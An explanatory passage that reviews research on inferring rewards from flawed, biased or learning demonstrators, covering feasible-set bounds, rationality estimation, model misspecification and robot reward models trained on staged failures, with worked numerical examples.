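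Let w be the unknown value of bread. The best plan earns w − 5 or 0, whichever is higher, and the park walker earns w − 8. If w is at least 5, the park walker loses exactly 3 compared with the best plan. If w is below 5, the loss is 8 − w, which is more than 3, so the observer can rule out those values. The person at home loses w − 5 whenever w is above 5, so a bound of 5 on that loss means w is at most 10. The feasible values run from 5 to 10, and the street is a best plan for all of them.

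A flawless walker would also have shown that w is at least 5, but could never have shown the upper limit. If the observer also learns that the park walker does at least 1 point better than the person at home, w must be at least 9. Kim and colleagues allow such comparisons as extra linear constraints.

### What the bounds can recover

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the most return that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the feasible set. They prove two limits on this error, both assuming the declared bounds are true.

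One upper limit on the error is the total difference between a demonstrator's time shares and the optimal ones, plus that demonstrator's bound. For example, a demonstrator who spends 5% of the time on the wrong actions differs by 0.10 in total, so with a bound of 0.05 the error is at most 0.15, on a scale where rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The same holds for any weighted average of demonstrators, which may be closer to optimal behaviour than any single demonstrator.

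The other theorem covers cases like the bakery, where nobody behaves almost optimally. If bread were worth only 4, taking the street would be 1 point worse than staying at home. The park walker would lose that point plus 3 more for the slower route, which exceeds the bound. In general, the data rule out a wrong reward if some demonstrator is as suboptimal as its bound allows under a correct reward and at least as suboptimal under the wrong one. A finite number of demonstrators can rule out all seriously wrong rewards in this way.

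Any slack in the bounds adds to the error. With a bound of 3.5 for the park walker, w could be as low as 4.5, which would make the street up to 0.5 points worse than staying at home. A new demonstrator rules out a reward only if its loss under that reward exceeds its bound, so more poor demonstrations with generous bounds may not rule out any more rewards.

A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward without any sign of the error. If the researcher declares that the person at home loses at most 2 points, the feasible values of w run from 5 to 7. A robot would still take the street on ordinary Saturdays, but during the roadworks it would stay at home when it should go through the park. If the researcher instead gives the park walker a bound of 2, no value of w fits, which exposes the mistake. The neural network version treats the constraints only as penalties, so even contradictory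 bounds only leave a penalty that training can't remove.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and gradually lowering them while monitoring the penalties and performance on validation data. Validation on data from an open street would not catch the roadworks error.

### Why pooled likelihoods and rankings can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct data for which the error limit for their method is as small as desired, while a maximum-entropy method keeps a large error. One good demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 99% of the time, and many bad ones always choose the other. The good demonstrator has a bound of 0.01, which rules out rewards that favour the wrong action by more than about 0.01. The bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which rules out nothing, so their number does not matter.

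A maximum-entropy method adds up the log likelihoods of all demonstrators, so the fitted reward depends on how many are good and how many are bad. Even if the method gives the good demonstrator β = 10 and the bad ones β = 1, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward favour the wrong action by more than 0.5. In a single choice like this one, no positive β makes a demonstrator prefer the worse action, so the method can fit the bad majority's choices only by reversing the reward. The proof covers only methods in which the researcher fixes each β in advance, not those that estimate it.

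Their example for rankings has three actions. An optimal demonstration takes the best action, two mediocre ones take it 1% of the time and otherwise take the middle action, and a bad one takes the worst. The labels correctly rank each of the first three above the bad one. If rewards must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the middle action gets all the reward, because rewarding it helps fit two labels, while rewarding the best action mainly helps fit one. Kim and colleagues extend this result to D-REX, which minimises the same loss. But the example never compares the optimal demonstration with the mediocre ones, whereas D-REX compares every noise level with every other.

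### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method in the 20 × 20 grid with portals, using 20 portals and up to 20 demonstrators. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single portal, a different one every time. The numbers show how much return the optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

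| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row supports the theorem about demonstrators who are all far from optimal. But a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, so the scores are informative only because the method avoids constant rewards. It does this by picking, from the feasible set, the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be worse.

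The maximum-entropy method used β = 1 for all demonstrators. Because the rewards had to add up to 1, the method couldn't compensate for an unsuitable β by scaling up the rewards, which may explain part of its error.

The language-model experiment used arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers, and checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the model did so 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. With the maximum-entropy method, it averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

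The feasible-set method had another advantage. Its baseline answers contained "unknown" in every call, so the training objective directly discouraged the mistake that all the demonstrators made. The maximum-entropy method had no such examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the bounds.

### Estimating β requires an anchor

A researcher often knows neither β nor a bound on it, and demonstrators differ. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that several language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

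Because choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, comparing demonstrators reveals only the ratio of their β values. Suppose a careful demonstrator picks the better of two actions 95.3% of the time and a careless one 73.1%. Their log odds are 3 and 1, so the careful demonstrator's β is three times as large. The actions might differ in value by 1 point, with β values of 3 and 1, or by 10 points, with β values of 0.3 and 0.1, and more data would not show which.

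One remedy is to estimate each person's β on a task with a known reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this by finding the β that makes the person's feedback on that task most probable. If somebody chooses between two options and picks the one worth 1 point more 88% of the time, β is about 2. If the same person then picks one of two options of unknown value 73% of the time, that option is better by about 0.5 points, assuming the person is equally careful in both tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward.

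Other methods fix the scale inside the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets rationality vary with the circumstances but fixes one term in the rationality formula, which sets the unit for the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates a mean and a standard deviation for the quality of each answer. Comparisons can't determine either, since multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number changes no prediction. The method therefore also uses the probability that an answer exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

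### Precision and bias: IRLEED

Low precision is not the only way to be a poor demonstrator. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also allow for people who misjudge what is valuable. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows a maximum-entropy policy with a precision β_i and a perceived reward

r_i = r + b_i

where r is the true reward that all demonstrators share and b_i is a personal bias. Somebody who wrongly believes the park is dangerous has a bias and avoids it consistently, while somebody who picks routes carelessly has a low β_i.

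When the reward is a weighted sum of features, training resembles ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The program predicts each demonstrator's feature counts and compares them with the recorded ones. It uses each person's differences to adjust that person's bias. To adjust the shared reward, it multiplies each person's differences by their β_i and adds the results, so precise demonstrators have more influence. If the simulated demonstrator collects more perceived reward than the real one did, the program lowers β_i.

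Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats the pooled demonstrations as if they came from one expert and matches their average feature counts. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that when each demonstrator contributes the same number of trajectories, the resulting policy can achieve only the demonstrators' average return. IRLEED can do better because it is designed to separate the shared reward from the demonstrators' mistakes.

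The split between the shared reward and the biases is not unique, even with the scale fixed. Adding an amount to the shared reward and subtracting it from every bias leaves all predictions the same. In the extreme case, the shared reward is zero and each demonstrator has their own unrelated reward. IRLEED discourages this by penalising large biases. If three walkers behave as if bread were worth 8, 9 and 13 points, the sum of squared biases is smallest when the shared value is the average, 10. A mistake that all three make would therefore stay in the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL.

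In gridworlds with 121 combinations of demonstrator precision and bias, policies from IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The improvement was largest for precise demonstrators with strong biases. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often. Ordinary IRL assigned too much reward to that corner, while IRLEED mostly corrected for the bias.

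For two control tasks, the researchers built IRLEED on top of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ), which learns a single Q-function that represents both the reward and the policy. The table gives returns relative to the best demonstrator:

| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, imprecise and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole, biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
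| Lunar Lander, imprecise and biased | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander, biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

These demonstrators suited IRLEED because their errors were almost exactly the kind it assumes. The researchers created them by adding a random bias to trained Q-values and, in the imprecise cases, sampling from a softmax.

In the Atari tests, adding recordings of human players to a simulated expert's games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert, while IQ's score barely changed. The human players had scored higher than the simulated expert, but their recordings were hard to use because they came from a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate. IRLEED's advantage here therefore came from handling mismatched data, not from detecting unskilled players.

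On the simulated robot Hopper, IRLEED did better than IQ when both learned from one good, one mediocre and one very poor trajectory. IRLEED still did worse with all three than with the good trajectory alone, so estimating quality worked less well than knowing which trajectory was good and using only that one. Only the gridworld tests examined the recovered reward itself.

A simpler model of skill avoids the scale problem. *REALM* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models on labels from many annotators, treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a uniformly random guess. With four possible answers and an expertise of 0.6, an annotator gives the best one 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% of the time. Because this is random replacement again, the estimated expertise can be used to decide whom to trust, but not to measure how much better one answer is than another. Pan and colleagues use a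 similar mixture for recorded behaviour and assume that all demonstrators share the same suboptimal component, which would not hold for specialists who each know a different portal.

### Demonstrators who get better

All these methods assume that each demonstrator's skill stays constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the demonstrator is still learning. The observer knows only roughly how fast the demonstrator improves, whereas Giles and Chan's observer knew the learning rule.

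If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss per step approaches zero over time, it can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, acting on this guess loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. If a learner takes the same action from the start, that action may be the only rewarding one, or all actions may be equally good.

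The observer can infer more if the learner chooses by a softmax with a known β and its value estimates converge to the truth. Taking the logarithm of how often the learner chooses each action and dividing by β then gives the Q-values in a state, up to an additive constant. For the earlier state with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the long-run frequencies at β = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, and their successive logarithms differ by 1, as the Q-values do.

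Early mistakes distort these counts, but their effect fades. If the learner chooses uniformly at random for its first 100 choices and follows the correct softmax afterwards, the expected frequencies put the best action 1.71 points above the worst after 1,000 choices and 1.97 points above it after 10,000. The true difference is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks nearly as fast as it would with a fixed demonstrator.

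Their guarantee weakens when some actions are rare, because a few chance occurrences then change the logarithm a lot. At β = 5, a fully trained learner would take the worst of the three actions about once in 22,000 choices, so most of the observed instances of that action may come from before the learner was fully trained.

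## When the assumed kind of error is wrong

To infer a reward from flawed demonstrations, a method needs a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Researchers often test such a method on demonstrations sampled from that same model. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, sampled actions from a softmax of Q-values and then used the same softmax, normally with the same β, as the likelihood. The assumption is then true by construction, so the test can't measure how well the method works when the assumption is false.

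Part of the result is guaranteed in advance. Suppose a program draws the true rewards from a Bayesian method's prior and the demonstrations from its likelihood. If the method computes the posterior exactly, the rewards to which it gives a probability of 90% will be the true ones 90% of the time. This follows from Bayes' rule and holds for any model of the demonstrator, however unlike a person. The test can still expose a programming error or a poor approximation, and it measures how much data the method needs. But it provides no evidence that the method suits people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that people's behaviour differs observably from data generated with the standard models.

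### A habit mistaken for a preference

The standard models treat every choice as an independent draw, so they predict that better choices will follow a mistake, but people often repeat their mistakes. Suppose the walker goes to the bakery through the park every Saturday out of habit, without enjoying it. The observer knows that bread is worth 10 points and that each minute of walking subtracts 1, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the walker also gets 4 points from enjoying the park. That would raise the return of the park trip from 2 to 6, just above the street's 5.

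At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker goes through the park 4.7% of the time if the park gives no pleasure and 73% of the time if it does. Each park trip favours the hypothesis that the park gives pleasure by 15.5 to 1. Four trips favour it by about 57,500 to 1, raising its probability from 0.1% to 98.3%. A robot that optimises the inferred reward would then take the longer route through the park on purpose.

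Assuming a noisier walker only delays this conclusion. At β = 0.1, the pleasant park becomes the more probable explanation after about 27 trips instead of 3. The walker made one mistake, settling on the wrong route, but each Saturday's trip enters the likelihood as new evidence. Errors like this are why inference with the wrong model can be worse than ignoring the demonstrations, as Chan and colleagues found.

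### Why overestimating β does more harm

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal et al., 2023) measures how a wrong β affects the inferred reward. The researchers used grids in which the colours of the squares determine the reward, with 1,000 candidate rewards. A simulated person gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or pressed an emergency stop during a robot's trajectory. To estimate β, the researchers collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. They then collected five pieces on an unknown reward and measured how much return a robot lost by optimising the average reward under the posterior.

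Their first test was circular in the sense above, except for the value of β. The demonstrators chose by a softmax of soft Q-values, so they followed the maximum-entropy policy, although the paper calls them Boltzmann-rational. When the demonstrators were very noisy, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value. When they were less noisy than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

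A choice between two options whose true values differ by 1 point shows where this asymmetry comes from:

| Assumed β | Probability of a correct choice under the true reward | Probability of a mistake under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 multiplies the likelihood of the true reward by 1.36 after a correct choice, but divides it by 40 after a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a mistake lowers this likelihood exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their claim that the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β if the person never errs is too strong, because a reward with a wider gap between the options makes the correct choice even more probable. But a correct choice never gives the true reward a likelihood below one divided by the number of options, so underestimating β cannot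 make the true reward look absurd.

They then gave the demonstrators biases that the inference method did not model. Each demonstrator was short-sighted, cared too much about the best moment of a trajectory, or misjudged the chances of good outcomes. Estimating β reduced the loss for the first two biases but not for optimism. One reason is that the β that best describes an optimist varies with the reward, so an estimate from known rewards does not carry over to unknown ones. With extreme optimism, no reward in the model produced behaviour close to the demonstrator's. Even for the first two biases, a method that knew the exact bias often did much better than one that estimated β.

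The inferred reward can also be wrong when the model of the demonstrator fits well. With a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax described the short-sighted demonstrator well and the best β hardly varied, but the method still did worse than one that accounted for the bias. When the demonstrator was this short-sighted, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

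People may be careful when comparing two videos and clumsy when steering a robot, so using one β for both can make the learner misinterpret the feedback and request the less informative kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are careful, since a careful person picks a good trajectory from all the possible ones. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even with the same β for both. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of many trajectories that provide no information about the reward, whereas the learner can choose two trajectories whose comparison will be useful.

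In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and using the correct values mattered most when the learner was deciding what to ask. In another, the default β of 1 was too high for every kind of feedback, and using the correct values mattered more when the learner was interpreting the answers.

The researchers also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the researchers estimated each person's β from their responses for the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations, particularly when the learner could choose what to ask for, but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The test was not circular, but it was very small, and the slippery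 controls made the demonstrations harder, which favours estimating β. People also had to pursue rewards assigned to them.

### Which mismatches the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which wrong assumptions are harmless with unlimited data. A learner assumes one kind of demonstrator but observes another, then picks a reward that explains the observed policy. The assumption is harmless if every reward the learner could pick leads to the right optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies correctly.

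| Assumed demonstrator | Actual demonstrators for which the optimal policies are still right | Actual demonstrators for which the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that sometimes take every action and take exactly the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy with a different β |

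A demonstrator who replaces 20% of actions with random ones meets the condition in the middle of the table if each state has a single best action. In the earlier state with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann learner finds the best action but concludes that the other two are equally good, because this demonstrator takes them equally often. The habitual park walker fails the condition because the walker's most frequent action is the wrong one.

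Maximum-entropy demonstrators can fail it too. In the earlier fork example, where stopping earns 1 and each exit earns 0.5, a maximum-entropy demonstrator with β = 1 goes to the fork 65% of the time. A Boltzmann learner concludes from this that the fork is worth 0.6 more than stopping, when it is worth 0.5 less.

The opposite mistake is just as serious. If each exit earns 1.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes to the fork 62% of the time. A maximum-entropy learner attributes most of the fork's appeal to the number of exits, infers that each is worth only 0.4, and recommends stopping. Both learners can fit their data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

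None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these to have small effects, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the effects can be large. Suppose a path gives a bonus of 90 points and, one step later, a penalty of 100. At γ = 0.9 the two cancel, so the demonstrator ignores them. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 calculates a net loss of 1 point, or of 100 points if both amounts are 100 times larger. Any error in γ, however small, would therefore lead the observer to reject the true reward if the cancelling amounts were large enough.

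The same paper proves that tiny changes in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. If one action is better by 0.001 points, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 50.025% of the time, so slightly undercounting that action can make the other look better. The proof relies on demonstrators with very weak preferences, so we can conclude little from it about people with strong ones.

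Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they show that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the demonstrator. Under those assumptions, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes exact.

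### Separating what people want from how they plan

An observer might try to avoid these mismatches by learning the reward and the demonstrator's errors together. But as Armstrong and Mindermann show, behaviour alone can't settle both. They construct three explanations, each a reward and a planner, that fit any policy at all:

| What the person wants | How the person plans | What a robot optimising this reward would do |
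|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | Always follows the observed policy | Anything |
| 1 point for each action they actually take | Picks the highest immediate reward | Copy the person, including mistakes |
| To avoid each action they actually take, which loses 1 point | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Avoid whatever the person does |

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the reward and the planner. A program can take any other explanation, however realistic, run its planner on its reward, and put the resulting policy into one of the three rows. This takes only a few extra instructions, so the three explanations are never much longer than the shortest one.

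Their claim that a realistic explanation is much longer is a conjecture, based on how precisely it would have to describe each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another of their results doesn't depend on this claim. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the earlier example of the person who hates bread and always picks the worst plan, gives a pair that takes about as long to describe as the original. So even if the true explanation were the shortest, preferring simpler explanations would hardly help to distinguish it from its exact opposite.

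If the observer can't rule out any reward, then whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this "no reason for despair", because modest assumptions about people may be enough. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the zero reward and the reversed explanations, but not the second row of the table, in which the reward function rewards every habit.

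A stronger assumption is that people plan almost like a noisy optimiser. Shah and co-authors used this assumption in 2019 with a neural network that starts as a noisily rational planner and adapts to the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this a promising first try. But according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shah and co-authors concluded that learning the planner involves significant practical difficulties.

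The argument also applies only to an observer who sees nothing but behaviour. If the observer knows what rewards people are pursuing in some cases, as in the tests of β above, it can learn how they plan and use this to infer unknown rewards in other cases. It must then assume that people plan the same way for assigned goals as for their own.

### Errors that persist over time

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address habits directly. They assume that a person picks a whole policy at random and then keeps to it, with better policies more likely:

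P(policy) ∝ (starting weight of the policy) × exp(β × expected return)

Past actions then help to predict future ones. A parameter α in the starting weights sets how consistent people are assumed to be. Low values favour policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. With β = 1 and α = 0.2, the value the researchers used, the model gives the park a probability of 12% on the first Saturday. After four park trips in a row, it gives the park 89% on the fifth Saturday, while the softmax of Q* would still give it 4.7%.

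This also changes what an observer can infer about the reward from the habit. In the extreme case where walkers always repeat their first choice, four park trips count as a single choice, so the probability that the walker enjoys the park rises from 0.1% to only 1.5%, instead of 98.3%. Another 50 trips would not raise it further, even if the walker really loves the park. The observer would need to see choices in other situations to recognise that preference.

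In realistic tasks there are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. The maximum-entropy policy, which they call Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Their model could learn about each player only from that player's moves in a game of under three minutes, yet it did nearly as well as behavioural cloning, which had trained on many recordings of other people.

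They also used the model to train robot partners, which worked better with a simulated human than partners trained on the maximum-entropy model. Giving the partners access to the human's earlier actions made little difference, so adapting to individual habits may not explain the improvement. All these tests used a known reward. The researchers expect a better model of behaviour to improve reward inference but leave this to future work.

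In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes a simpler extension that keeps the choices independent but lets β depend on the state. This can represent people who are careless only in certain situations. But a positive β never makes the worse action more likely than the better one, so it can't represent a firm habit of choosing the wrong route.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

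*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling the demonstrator. Its method, SRI, trains on many tasks, each with some behaviour and the true rewards of some states. One network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. For a new task, SRI needs only the behaviour.

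With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average reward under the correct posterior, whatever errors the demonstrators make. The proof requires that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data and that training finds the best possible network.

The researchers trained SRI on 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. They scored the resulting robots by the fraction of the distance to the goal they covered. In a task that required moving an object, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Robots trained on SRI's reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true reward. Imitation methods scored 0 or less. SRI also did well when demonstrators reached for a place that was wrong in a consistent way, because it could learn the relationship between that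 place and the goal.

The method needs many labels for hard tasks. With demonstrators who circled a wrong position, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered SRI's score from 0.78 to 0.02 on the object-moving task and from 0.93 to 0.50 on a simpler reaching task. If the labelled states did not cover everywhere a robot might go, it sometimes found places where the predicted reward was wrongly high.

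Schwarzer and colleagues' tests are partly circular, even though they do not use a softmax as the likelihood. The same program generated the training and test demonstrations, so the kind of error never changed. The guarantee would no longer apply if a user trained SRI on scripted mistakes and then used it on people.

### Modelling the cause of the error

Explicit models of what people forget or misunderstand can explain behaviour that looks like a preference. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate agents that plan sensibly but lose memories. Each agent has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. At each step, it forgets each sighting with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, the agent looks several times before leaving. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and walks back to check. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that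 the agent likes the room.

The researchers' method keeps many guesses about θ and about what the agent remembers, and gives more weight to those that better predict the agent's actions. After 100 steps, the estimate of θ was off by 0.0087 on average. However, the agents had exactly the kind of memory loss the method assumed. The method was also given the reward and inferred only θ, so the experiment does not test whether modelling memory improves reward inference.

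For preference pairs, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β from one label to the next. Their example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, who is outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people consider it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that such a bias influenced the chosen answer, and the method sets

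β = σ(k × (threshold − D))

With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. Because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, a correct answer to a tricky question keeps its influence.

Suppose a question has four preference labels, three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. With any fixed β, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the biased answer scores ln(3)/β higher, so changing β changes the size of the error but not its direction. With the two values above, however, the loss is lowest when the correct answer scores about 3.6 points higher.

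Horter and colleagues tested this on questions about 29 cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. A language model trained with the varying β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. When five labels in six were biased, the model trained with the varying β was still correct 53.5% of the time.

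The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The researchers also needed questions with known correct answers to choose k and the threshold, and 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge. No such examples exist when people disagree about what the unbiased answer is. The researchers also acknowledge that using a language model to overrule what people said they preferred risks paternalism.

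## Manufactured failures for robot reward models

A researcher who stages a robot's mistakes knows what went wrong in each recording without having to infer it from a model of the demonstrator. Roboticists use these recordings to train reward models, which take a video and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the plate", and output a score for the robot's progress. Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. The rest of their training data is mainly successful demonstrations, which don't show how to score a failure.

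### Why successful recordings lead to generous scores

A common training method assumes that a successful demonstration makes steady progress, so frame t of a video with T frames gets a target score of t/T. When a robot pours nuts onto a plate, the elapsed time, the tilt of the cup and the number of nuts on the plate all increase together. A network can fit the targets by basing its scores on any of the three, but those scores will differ if the nuts land on the table instead. This is the bakery problem again, and more successful recordings would not solve it.

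In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgement. ReWiND was trained on successful recordings and edited versions of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress in each frame. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. The test videos came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people score real robots' attempts at a task from 0 to 100. The researchers used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each and counted how often a model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator.

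The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

Scoring a good attempt too low also causes ordering errors, so these figures alone don't show that the models' scores are too high. The individual videos suggest that they are. In one, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high scores. In another, nuts spill outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

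Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included frame-by-frame scores for a failed attempt. The researchers got these scores by having GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and keeping an answer that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the improvement on an unfamiliar task could be smaller.

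Tian and colleagues argue for collecting more failures even though vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web, because such data rarely show which robot behaviour a person would reject. People can judge the same attempts without feeling any forces, so the models' lack of touch and sound is a weak objection to collecting more failures. Failures in the data are also needed to measure how often a model gives a failure a high score, even if the model outputs an estimate of its uncertainty.

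A popular test of reward models checks whether scores rise through a successful video. This can hide the problem because any score that increases with time will pass, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). They tested 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter recordings, but the scores during an attempt followed the course of the recording more closely than the state of the task.

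### Editing successful recordings

The easiest way to make a failed demonstration is to edit a successful one. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this by playing part of the video backwards. It cuts the video at a random frame i, then appends the k frames before it in reverse order. The target score rises to i/T, where T is the number of frames in the original video, and falls back to (i − k)/T. With 100 frames, i = 60 and k = 20, it rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.40. If the gripper closes on a cup at frame 60, the edited video looks as if the robot lost its grip and backed away.

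Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and target scores, summed over the frames. The program also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets every target score for these pairs to zero. For example, pairing a video of a robot closing a door with the instruction to pick up a cup trains the network to score the video as no progress towards picking up the cup.

To test the method, the researchers collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the true order was 0.82 with rewound videos in the training data and 0.56 without them.

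In another of their tests, giving the network the position of every frame, instead of only the first, made its scores follow time more closely in successful videos of new tasks (0.85 instead of 0.79). But its ranking of failed and successful attempts got worse, falling from 0.82 to 0.71, probably because the network partly relied on counting frames.

Rewinding can produce impossible events, such as spilled nuts jumping back into a cup. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the network will never have to score such events in use. A rewound success also contains no new kinds of accident, which is a more serious limitation. If the robot never hit the bowl in the original, the reversed version won't show a collision either. This limitation fits with ReWiND's poor results on complex tasks in Tian and colleagues' comparison.

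Even so, the learned reward was good enough to train real robots. An hour of practice raised the average success rate on five two-armed tasks from 12% to 68%. A person also told the learning algorithm when an attempt had succeeded, so training did not depend on the learned reward alone.

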